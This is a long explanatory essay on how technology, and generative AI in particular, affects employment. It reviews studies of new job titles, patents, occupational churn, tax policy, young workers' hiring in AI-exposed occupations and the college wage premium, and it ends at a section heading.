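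New work pays slightly better too. Workers in new titles earn 1.8 per cent more than similar people doing older work in the same occupation, industry and county. For titles linked to new technology, such as database administrator, the premium is 3.8 per cent. For others, such as conference planner, it is 1 per cent. The premium is largest in the newest jobs:

| When the Census Bureau added the title | Extra pay relative to jobs that existed in 1970 |
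|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 per cent |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6 per cent |
| 2000–2018 | +4.7 per cent |

Autor and colleagues think that workers in new jobs earn more because few people yet have the expertise those jobs require, and that the premium fades as others acquire it. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if the jobs of the 1970s had never paid especially well. If the explanation is right, new work raises the value of human labour only while it is new, and an economy has to keep creating new work to hold wages up.

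### Inventions that replace and inventions that complement

In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues studied where new work comes from by comparing the text of every American patent for an invention from 1920 to 2018 with a government list of each occupation's tasks and with its job titles in the census index, which indicate what the occupation produces. They classed a patent as automating if it resembled the tasks, because the invention might do the work instead of the worker, and as complementing if it resembled the titles, because the invention might improve or extend what the worker provides.

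For example, their software classed a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine as automating the work of mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails as complementing the occupation that includes nail technicians. A patent could fall into both groups or neither.

Occupations with more complementing patents gained more new job titles, while automating patents had no such effect. The two kinds of patent also affected employment in opposite directions. Inventors may be drawn to growing occupations, so the researchers used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to isolate inventions that did not respond to current hiring. The table gives the estimated change in an occupation's employment over a decade from exposure to 10 per cent more patents of each kind.

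| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Complementing inventions | +0.5 per cent | +0.3 per cent |
| Automating inventions | −0.3 per cent (too imprecise to distinguish from zero) | −0.5 per cent |

Inventions that automate work seem to have become more damaging to employment, and those that complement workers less helpful. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the same shift in the industry accounts, which are a quite different kind of data. But the researchers who studied the inventions say their measures are too new to settle whether automation has sped up, and the margins of error are wide. They compared occupations with each other, so their estimates, like those from the local studies of robots, do not add up to a national total. Employment lost in one occupation may have moved to another.

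The creation of new work depends on demand as well as invention. After 1990, occupations that faced more competition from Chinese imports gained fewer new job titles, although they had not lagged in the previous twenty years. Occupations whose customers increased as the population aged, such as practical nursing, gained more. Import competition therefore eliminated factory workers' jobs and also prevented some of the new jobs that would have grown out of them.

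### Was the disruption unusual?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also thought change might be too fast for workers to adapt. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers measured the speed of change since 1880 in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025). They sorted American workers into 20 broad groups of occupations and calculated "churn", the total change in the groups' shares of employment over a decade. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn, and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, which adds 1.4.

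By this measure the most disruptive period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 points, railway jobs gave way to road transport, and office work expanded. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest since the series began. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), an earlier think-tank study, also found that occupational churn was at a historic low. *Race Against the Machine* came out in 2011, during that calm period, yet it argued that technology was outrunning people's ability to keep up.

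This is strong evidence against their view that change is unusually fast, but it doesn't show whether new work kept up with automation. Churn measures changes in each group's share of jobs, not in the total number of jobs, so it would be zero if every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs. It also misses changes within the 20 groups and includes changes that had nothing to do with machines, such as a shift in what people buy.

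A calm labour market can even be a bad sign, because someone who moves to a better-paid factory job adds as much to churn as someone whose job vanishes. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement and reinstatement together came to 0.95 per cent a year before 1987 and 1.05 per cent afterwards. The total turnover of tasks hardly changed, but displacement made up more of it. The earlier decades were turbulent partly because new kinds of work were drawing people off the farms.

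The period of low churn may also be over. When Deming and colleagues measured the decade's change up to 2022 instead of 2019, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and it was slightly higher still when measured up to 2024. These periods are longer than a decade and include the pandemic, both of which raise measured churn.

Retail is the clearest example of this change. Employers had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, although the economy had added more than 19 million jobs. Deming and his co-authors think that online shops, which use AI to recommend products and manage stock, probably caused much of this decline. Over the same period, the number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million, and the number of light delivery drivers grew by 29 per cent. The new warehouse jobs outnumber those lost on the shop floor, but they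 are often in different places and aren't necessarily open to or suitable for the same people.

### Can anyone steer it?

In Brynjolfsson's books with McAfee, technology advanced rapidly and people had to adapt, but his later essay *The Turing Trap* (2022) treated the direction of technology as a choice. The title refers to the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine could count as intelligent if its conversation was indistinguishable from a person's. Brynjolfsson argued that this goal of imitating people had led AI researchers towards machines that replace workers, when they could build machines that let workers do new things.

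The trap is political as well as economic. If machines can do what workers do, workers lose their bargaining power and much of their ability to demand a share of the gains. The people who control the machines then have no reason to change course, and those who want a change can no longer bring it about. If machines instead extend what people can do, workers remain indispensable and can still demand a share.

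Brynjolfsson also thought imitation was the less valuable goal. He imagined that the inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because nobody was making those. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before.

He thought that engineers, business executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to imitate. For policymakers, his main example was tax. The top federal rate is 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. He held the same view in an August 2026 interview with the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*. He said that tax policy was "very skewed toward favoring capital versus labor" and that the federal government was in effect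 guiding managers to replace workers with machines.

Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo made the fullest case that the tax system favours automation in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimated that labour is taxed at between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent, while equipment and software were taxed at about 10 per cent in the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the tax reform of 2017. Suppose that tax adds 28 per cent to the cost of a worker and 5 per cent to the cost of a machine. A firm will then replace a worker who costs $100 before tax with a machine that costs up to $121 before tax. The firm saves money, but the country spends $121 on a job that a person would have done for $100. Such a tax system can encourage so-so automation in particular, since firms would buy a machine that is far cheaper than a person anyway.

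They calculated that the best possible taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent, a large gain, and labour's share of income by about 0.8 percentage points. Labour's share has fallen by more than 7 points since 2000, so on these figures the tax code explains only a small part of that decline.

One objection is that a tax break for equipment also lowers the cost of machines that complement workers. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), Mark Curtis and colleagues studied American factories that benefited from more generous tax write-offs for investment. The factories bought more equipment and hired more people, because lower costs let them expand. Their workers' average pay did not rise. This is direct evidence that subsidising capital does not have to reduce employment, at least in the firms that receive the subsidy, although they may have taken some of their extra sales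 from rivals.

Another objection is that no one can reliably sort inventions into those that imitate people and those that extend them. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that a machine that replaces one person's skill can extend another's. Navigation software replaced the knowledge of the streets that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring, but it also allowed many people without that knowledge to drive for a living. In *New Frontiers*, the occupations with the most automating patents also tended to have the most complementing ones. An official who wanted to tax only inventions that imitate people would often have to separate the two kinds within one industry, and sometimes within one invention.

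How firms use a machine may matter more than what kind of machine it is. In *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri studied Finnish manufacturers that received subsidies for advanced technology. The firms took on more workers, and their mix of skills did not change, because they mostly used the technology to make new products rather than to make old ones with fewer people.

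Governments may have more influence through what they buy and build. Autor and colleagues traced some of the new work of the 1940s to the factories that the United States built during the Second World War, which created demand for new specialities in particular places. That programme was huge, military and not designed to produce new occupations, so it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary government could achieve. But it shows that the supply of new work responds to demand, and that the demand need not come from inventors.

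## What has generative AI done to jobs so far?

The industry accounts and patent data that economists used to compare automation with new work end in 2017 and 2018. Generative AI came into wide use only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists studying its effects have therefore turned to payroll records, job advertisements, online CVs and surveys, which are available sooner but usually cover fewer people.

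Erik Brynjolfsson is one of those economists. In August 2025 he and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, published a study of payroll data that set off much of the current debate, and a year later they revised it with data up to June 2026. They saw no sign that AI had caused the widespread job losses Brynjolfsson seemed to fear in 2012. The losses they did find were among young workers in the occupations where AI can do the most.

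### What the payroll records cover

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymised records from ADP, which handles payroll for American firms with more than 26 million employees. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Using the same firms throughout (a balanced panel) keeps ADP's own gains and losses of customers from looking like hiring and firing, but it leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. Large firms and workers in AI-exposed occupations also make up a larger share of the sample than of the economy as a whole.

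An occupation's AI exposure is an estimate of the share of its tasks that current AI could do or speed up. The study's main measure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in a government list of each occupation's tasks. A task counts fully if a language model could halve the time it takes without making the result worse, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do that. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three of which count fully and four of which count half, has an exposure of 0.5.

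The other measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, describes what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do rather than what AI could do. It separates requests in which Claude does the task for the user from those in which the user works through the task with Claude or learns from it. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues treat the first kind as a sign that AI substitutes for workers and the second as a sign that it complements them.

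They then sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment in the panel grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 per cent.

### Where the 19 per cent comes from

The picture changes when they look only at workers aged 22 to 25.

| Employment at ages 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
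|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap is the study's headline figure, but it is easy to misread as a 19 per cent fall in employment. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of jobs rose by about 10 per cent.

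The gap can also overstate the number of jobs lost. Suppose that exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and that five people who would have taken exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead. Nobody is out of work, but 95 divided by 105 is 0.905, a gap of 9.5 per cent. Some of the real gap probably comes from this kind of switching. Switching cannot explain the whole gap, though, because total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 2 per cent while every older group grew. Exposed occupations accounted for 57 per cent of the age group's jobs in 2022, so their decline removed about 6 per cent of its employment, and growth in other occupations added back only about 4 per cent.

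The effect on the national total is tiny in either case. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the panel, so the exposed jobs they lost come to at most 0.6 per cent of all jobs in it. Slightly faster hiring among older workers would offset that loss, so the total can look healthy while graduates struggle.

The headline gap has grown with each version of the study, from 13 per cent to 16 and then 19, partly because the method changed. The first two figures, including the one in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), came from a statistical model that allowed for shocks to each firm, while the latest is the simple ratio in the table. On that ratio, the gap widened by four points instead of six, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

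### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment in an occupation can shrink because more people leave or because fewer people join. If a firm has 100 junior staff, loses 30 a year and hires 30, the number stays the same. If departures drop to 24 and hires to 18, the number falls to 94, even though the firm has not sacked anyone and its junior staff are less likely to leave.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and that the drop was no smaller in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. The gap that opened between these occupations after 2022 was in hiring. But Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found suggestive signs in California's unemployment insurance claims that layoffs had risen among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

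A firm can destroy jobs without layoffs. The official American count of job losses includes a job lost when a workplace leaves a post empty after somebody quits and fills no new ones. The person harmed is someone who would have applied for the post, rather than the worker who quit, and records of displaced workers do not include such would-be applicants.

The losses are also in the occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on this measure of automation. The effect shrinks with age. Complementary use had no clear effect on young workers but was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. The researchers regard this pattern as their most direct evidence about how AI affects jobs.

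The researchers suggest that one possible reason young workers are more affected is that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on it, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the share of workers with degrees. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, even after that adjustment.

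Pay, by contrast, has barely responded. Base salaries grew at similar rates in exposed and less exposed jobs, for both new hires and existing staff. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects. Employers are also often slow to cut salaries, so pay may lag behind employment.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen wrote that they could not yet answer this question definitively. They call their six facts descriptive and list several reasons for caution.

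The most important alternative explanation involves education. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, while college graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, would therefore look like an effect of AI. The table shows how the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when the researchers allow for different explanations. It uses firms that ADP's records cover from 2018 onwards.

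| Allowing for | Employment growth at ages 22 to 25, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 (too imprecise to distinguish from zero) |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the effect is closer to 18, but if colleges or graduates had problems unrelated to AI, it is closer to 9. They also point out that the same divergence appears in occupations with few graduates, including among workers in their late twenties, which is good evidence that problems with colleges don't explain all of it. In occupations where most workers have degrees, though, young people's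 employment fell overall, and the more exposed occupations did only slightly worse than the less exposed ones.

The second caveat is that exposed jobs for young people began to decline relative to less exposed jobs before ChatGPT. They boomed during the pandemic, and their lead over less exposed jobs grew by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020. That lead has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall returned it to its 2018 and 2019 level by about November 2022. The other 17 came after the pandemic boom had unwound, and they are the part of the decline that matters for the study.

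The gap is also much smaller in national data. The American Community Survey allows a comparison only up to 2024. By then, young workers' employment had grown 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in the ADP panel is 13 points over the same period. The two estimates are close in professional, information and financial services, where both exceed 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people did comparatively well in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain some of the difference.

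Probably the most serious reason not to apply the 19 per cent figure to the whole country is that young people who do not get jobs at ADP's large, established clients may find similar work at firms outside the panel. However, the Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry in government administrative records, which makes the direction of the effect more believable than its size.

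Some evidence does suggest that AI is the cause. In the states where people use Claude most, relative to the size of the workforce, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 per cent. The decline was smallest in the states that use it least. But the states that use it most also tend to have large technology industries, which had other problems after 2022.

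### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet of Google argued in January 2026 that higher rates were a likelier cause of the decline in AI-exposed jobs than AI. According to a research review for the think tank Brookings, they found that job advertisements fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before the public could use ChatGPT. Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared. Google has an interest in this explanation, but the dates are hard to dispute.

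Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI. Construction, for example, suffers when mortgages become expensive but is not very exposed to AI. This is why their estimate does not change when they allow for interest rates. They also noted that the gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

The reply about the dates is stronger than the one about sensitivity. The researchers admit that their measure of sensitivity is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods. It may miss what happened in 2022, when higher rates made it harder for software firms to raise money. Excluding technology firms and computing occupations makes little difference to the results, but consulting or advertising firms could also have cut back for financial reasons. Interest rates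 may well explain why the decline started when it did, but they don't explain well why it was still getting worse in mid-2026.

A related explanation is that many firms, especially in technology, hired too many people in 2021. This could account for the 13 points that merely reversed the boom. It could also explain some of what came later, because a firm that hired many graduates in 2021 may need few juniors until those people leave or are promoted. But this effect should fade after a few years, and the gap has widened instead.

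Remote work is an alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that firms whose staff work from home hire fewer beginners, perhaps because beginners are hard to train at a distance. They found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied the same method to ADP data, the link remained. They also found the gap in jobs that people mostly cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

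The two teams used different data, so neither result settles the question. Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and online professional profiles and identified juniors by role, while the ADP study identified them by age. The two causes may also work together. Jobs that people can do entirely on a screen are easier to do from home and to delegate to a language model, and firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

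William Rodgers and Alice Kassens suggest a simpler explanation. When employers generally hire less and fire less, people just starting out suffer most because they have no job to keep. Occupations exposed to AI usually recruit people at 22 or later, after college, so a general slowdown in hiring would hurt young people there more than in occupations whose workers start at 18. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that they see a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not need a degree.

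### Firms and workers that use AI

Exposure measures cannot show whether anybody at a given workplace uses AI. Several economists have tried to compare users with non-users directly.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots with those whose employers did not. Encouragement raised the share who used chatbots from 47 to 83 per cent. It had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time.

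This estimate of almost no effect is unusually precise, but it covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work on their own. The study also follows people who already had jobs. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, a study of existing workers is not the best way to detect it.

According to AI World, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied hiring using CVs and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From the first quarter of 2023, junior hiring slowed sharply at adopters, while senior employment kept growing. Graduates of middle-ranking universities fared worst. These findings match the payroll evidence, which uses a different kind of data. The definition of an adopter is the study's weak point, because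 a firm that advertises for an AI integrator may also be reorganising in other ways, and many firms use AI without hiring anybody to introduce it.

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years, although the executives expected modest job cuts in the next three. Executives know their firm's headcount well but may not notice that it has stopped recruiting graduates in one department. Their public statements deserve more suspicion than their survey answers because, as the review for Brookings points out, a chief executive would sooner attribute layoffs to AI than admit to having hired too many people.

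The French evidence is consistent with both accounts. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) shows that hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Departures have fallen too, and firms that say they use AI intensively have about the same total employment as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office occupations. It also reports that the jobs people can most easily do from home are the easiest to automate, so the French evidence does not separate the effects of AI from those of remote work either.

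Economists at DG Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, concluded in June 2026 that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the technology was too new and few firms had adopted it. They noted that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT.

### Why unemployment has hardly moved

Studies of unemployment and the mix of occupations have mostly found nothing unusual. The Budget Lab at Yale, led by Martha Gimbel, compared how quickly the American mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT appeared with how quickly it changed after 1984, as computers spread through offices, and after 1996, as the internet did. The pace was similar, and it did not speed up after ChatGPT's release.

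The Yale result offers young workers limited reassurance, because its measure would hardly register the changes that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found. On their figures, the exposed occupations' share of jobs at ages 22 to 25 fell from 57 per cent to about 52. If that age group is a tenth of the workforce, the shift changes the national mix of occupations by only half a percentage point. The Yale result is still good evidence against an upheaval across the whole labour market, which the payroll study did not find either.

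In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic measured occupations' exposure to AI by combining what language models could do with what people use Claude for at work, giving more weight to automated uses. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022. But people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 per cent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Older workers showed no such fall. Anthropic makes Claude and so has an interest in the findings, though it is not obvious which result would suit it better.

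Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that unemployment had risen less in highly exposed occupations than in others. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never had a job are not counted in any occupation. Comparing unemployment across occupations therefore misses some of the people a hiring slowdown would hurt most.

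Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided this problem by looking at all recent graduates. They used the same survey for June, July and August 2026, the first summer when they thought AI use at work might be widespread enough to matter. Graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. They found some sign of higher unemployment linked to occupations that people can do remotely.

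Their result limits how bad things can be, although the survey includes few recent graduates in any one month and could miss a small rise. Their result and the payroll study's can both be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop is employed, but in a less exposed occupation. In November 2026, Statistics Canada also reported no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring. It found that the hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

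### The white-collar jobs that never appeared

The largest recent estimate of a shortfall comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the two organisations extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment to 2026. The trend would have led to about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the roughly 31.9 million that exist. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Like the Stanford researchers, the two organisations concluded that employers had mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off.

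An estimate of this kind depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly since 2019 even without AI, for example because baby boomers were retiring, it would have reached only about 32.3 million jobs, and the shortfall would be about 0.4 million. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had already pointed to over-hiring, alongside AI and firms' attempts to streamline their work. It dated the first job losses in finance, information and professional services to late 2022, which is too early for AI to have caused them.

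The report also found that entry-level jobs had fallen as a share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely. In the year to June 2026, their share in those industries was between 3 and 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. In an industry where entry-level jobs normally made up 20 per cent of advertisements, that would mean a drop to between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent. The change is in the direction expected from the other studies, but it is small.

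The figures for the whole economy matter more for the balance between job creation and job destruction. White-collar employers cut a net 700,000 jobs, while other employers created more than six times as many. The compensation argument predicts this pattern, but it does not follow that people who lost white-collar jobs took the new ones, or that savings on white-collar work funded them. An ageing population, for example, would need more nurses and carers even without AI.

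### Counting the jobs AI has created

AI creates jobs for people who build and install the systems, label the training data and construct data centres. LinkedIn's *A New World of Work* (2026), a January press release, put the number of new jobs at more than 1.3 million worldwide, in roles such as AI engineer and data annotator. It also reported that hiring was about 20 per cent below its pre-pandemic level. LinkedIn's figures come from what members write on their profiles, so the total includes some software engineers who changed their title to AI engineer but whose jobs already existed.

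Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,250 American workers about AI in the summer of 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. Another 9 per cent linked a promotion to AI. The results surprised Dixon, who calls himself a pessimist about AI.

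The survey's ratio of two jobs created by AI for each one destroyed is hard to take literally. Some 163 million Americans have jobs, and 6 per cent of them is almost 10 million people, more than seven times LinkedIn's count for the entire world. Respondents must have understood "a job that did not exist before AI" broadly, perhaps to include an old job with new software. The 3 per cent who say they lost a job, or about 5 million people, may also be wrong about the cause, since workers rarely know exactly why their employer let them go. More importantly, the question about losses misses people who were never hired, the main concern of most of the other studies.

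Data centres create many temporary jobs but few permanent ones. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that a typical large data centre employed about 1,700 local workers during construction and about 160 afterwards. Today's sites are much bigger, but the pattern is likely to hold. These jobs are hard to identify in official statistics, which count the people who wire data centres as construction electricians, together with those who work on houses. When AI companies stop building, these jobs will disappear without any machine having replaced the workers.

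Much new work also consists of tasks added to existing jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4 per cent of the workers they surveyed, including some who did not use chatbots themselves. Teachers, for example, now have to work out whether a pupil or a chatbot wrote the homework. A school may eventually need more staff to do this, but no statistic will count their positions as AI jobs.

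Job losses are easier to measure than job gains because they happen in occupations that official statistics already track. An economist can compare the number of customer service agents in 2022 with the number now, but new occupations have no earlier figure to compare with. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes how hard it is for official data to capture work that emerges from new technologies. The Census Bureau took decades to give aeroplane designers their own title. The ADP panel also includes only firms that existed in January 2021, so it leaves out companies founded later to sell generative AI.

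Studies of exposed occupations are therefore likely to find the harm from AI before they find the benefits, even if the two are the same size. But there may not be many uncounted jobs. Americans have been starting businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic, but early research suggests that companies built around AI have fewer employees than other start-ups, and that those employees are more technical and more senior. If that pattern continues, the new firms will not employ many of the graduates whom older firms have stopped hiring.

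## Did computers reward special skills and devalue ordinary ones?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2014 that there had never been a better time to have special skills, or a worse time to have only ordinary ones. They were writing eight years before ChatGPT, about the effects of personal computers, office software and factory automation since about 1980, so pay and employment over those decades are the fairest test of the claim. The result depends on whether "special skills" means a degree or the ability to do things that computers cannot.

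### The race between education and technology

Skill-biased technical change raises demand for more educated or skilled workers relative to others. Brynjolfsson gave Bernstein and Raman the usual argument for it. American college enrolment doubled between 1960 and 1980, which should have made graduates cheaper to hire. Yet from the early 1980s graduates' pay rose, while most other workers' pay stagnated or fell. The Cleveland Fed (2025), a regional branch of the US central bank, explains that when the supply and price of something rise together, demand for it must be growing faster than supply. Brynjolfsson suspected that the spread of the personal computer at about the same time was no coincidence.

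The Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz call this a race between education and technology. Technology keeps raising the demand for graduates, and colleges keep turning out more of them. The college premium is the percentage by which graduates out-earn people whose education ended with high school. It rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster. A simplified form of the standard model is

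log(graduates' pay ÷ others' pay) = D − (1/σ) × log(number of graduates ÷ number of others)

D is the relative demand for graduates, and σ measures how easily employers can substitute one kind of worker for the other. Suppose graduates earn 50 per cent more than other workers, σ is 2.5, and the ratio of graduates to other workers rises by half. If D stays the same, the wage premium falls to 28 per cent. It stays at 50 per cent only if D grows enough to offset the extra graduates.

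*Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) compares the weekly pay of Americans aged 25 to 64 from 1961 to 2023. The table combines its figures for 1961 and 2023 with figures for 1980 and 2000 from the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*.

| Year | College premium |
|---|---|
| 1961 | 47 per cent |
| 1980 | 39 per cent |
| 2000 | 79 per cent |
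| 2023 | 75 per cent |

Brynjolfsson told Bernstein and Raman that the flood of graduates had not pushed down their relative pay, but it did in the 1970s, when the baby boomers were leaving college. The college wage premium then doubled in twenty years. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, slides for a 2025 talk, Katz compared the years after 1980 with the four decades before. He attributed about three-quarters of the change to slower growth in the supply of graduates and only a quarter to faster growth in demand. He also dates the rise in demand for educated workers to about 1820, long before computers. Technology raised demand for graduates throughout, but the years after 1980 were unusually good for them mostly because supply grew more slowly.

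The claim that there had "never been a worse time" for workers with ordinary skills was roughly true of the pay of men with only a high school education. Bengali and colleagues found that these men's real pay has mostly fallen since 1980. Women with the same schooling earned more over time, so the claim was true of their pay only relative to that of women with degrees, which grew faster until about 2000.

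### Which skills could computers replace?

The race account treats technology as favouring educated people but does not explain why. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain this in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by asking what computers do. They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. The computers of the late twentieth century were far faster, but they too followed explicit instructions.

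Autor and his co-authors call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so is much of what bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators did. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them down. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell". Some nonroutine tasks, such as managing people or arguing a legal case, require judgement and persuasion. Others, such as driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled cheque, are things almost any adult can do.

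In their model, computers can do routine work exactly as people do, so nobody will pay a person more for it than the computer costs. Nonroutine workers, by contrast, become more productive when routine work is plentiful, as a lawyer does when searching old cases takes minutes. If the two kinds of work are equally important in production,

output = √(routine work by people and computers) × √(nonroutine work)

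and the two wages always multiply to the same number. Suppose both kinds of work pay $20 an hour. If the cost of computing halves, routine work pays $10 and nonroutine work pays $40. People who are reasonably good at nonroutine work will switch to it, so the number of people doing routine work falls as well as its pay.

The economists tested this with official descriptions of what each occupation involved and census data on who worked in it between 1960 and 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, while nonroutine mental work grew. The shift was small in the 1960s, before computers were common. It was faster in industries that were adopting computers quickly, and it occurred among workers at every level of education. The economists estimated that the shift could explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this came from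 changes within occupations, such as secretaries typing fewer letters and organising more meetings.

The ideal experiment would compare two otherwise identical countries, only one of which had cheap computers. No one could run it, but the pattern by date and industry is much stronger evidence than the fact that graduates' pay rose as computers spread.

### The missing middle

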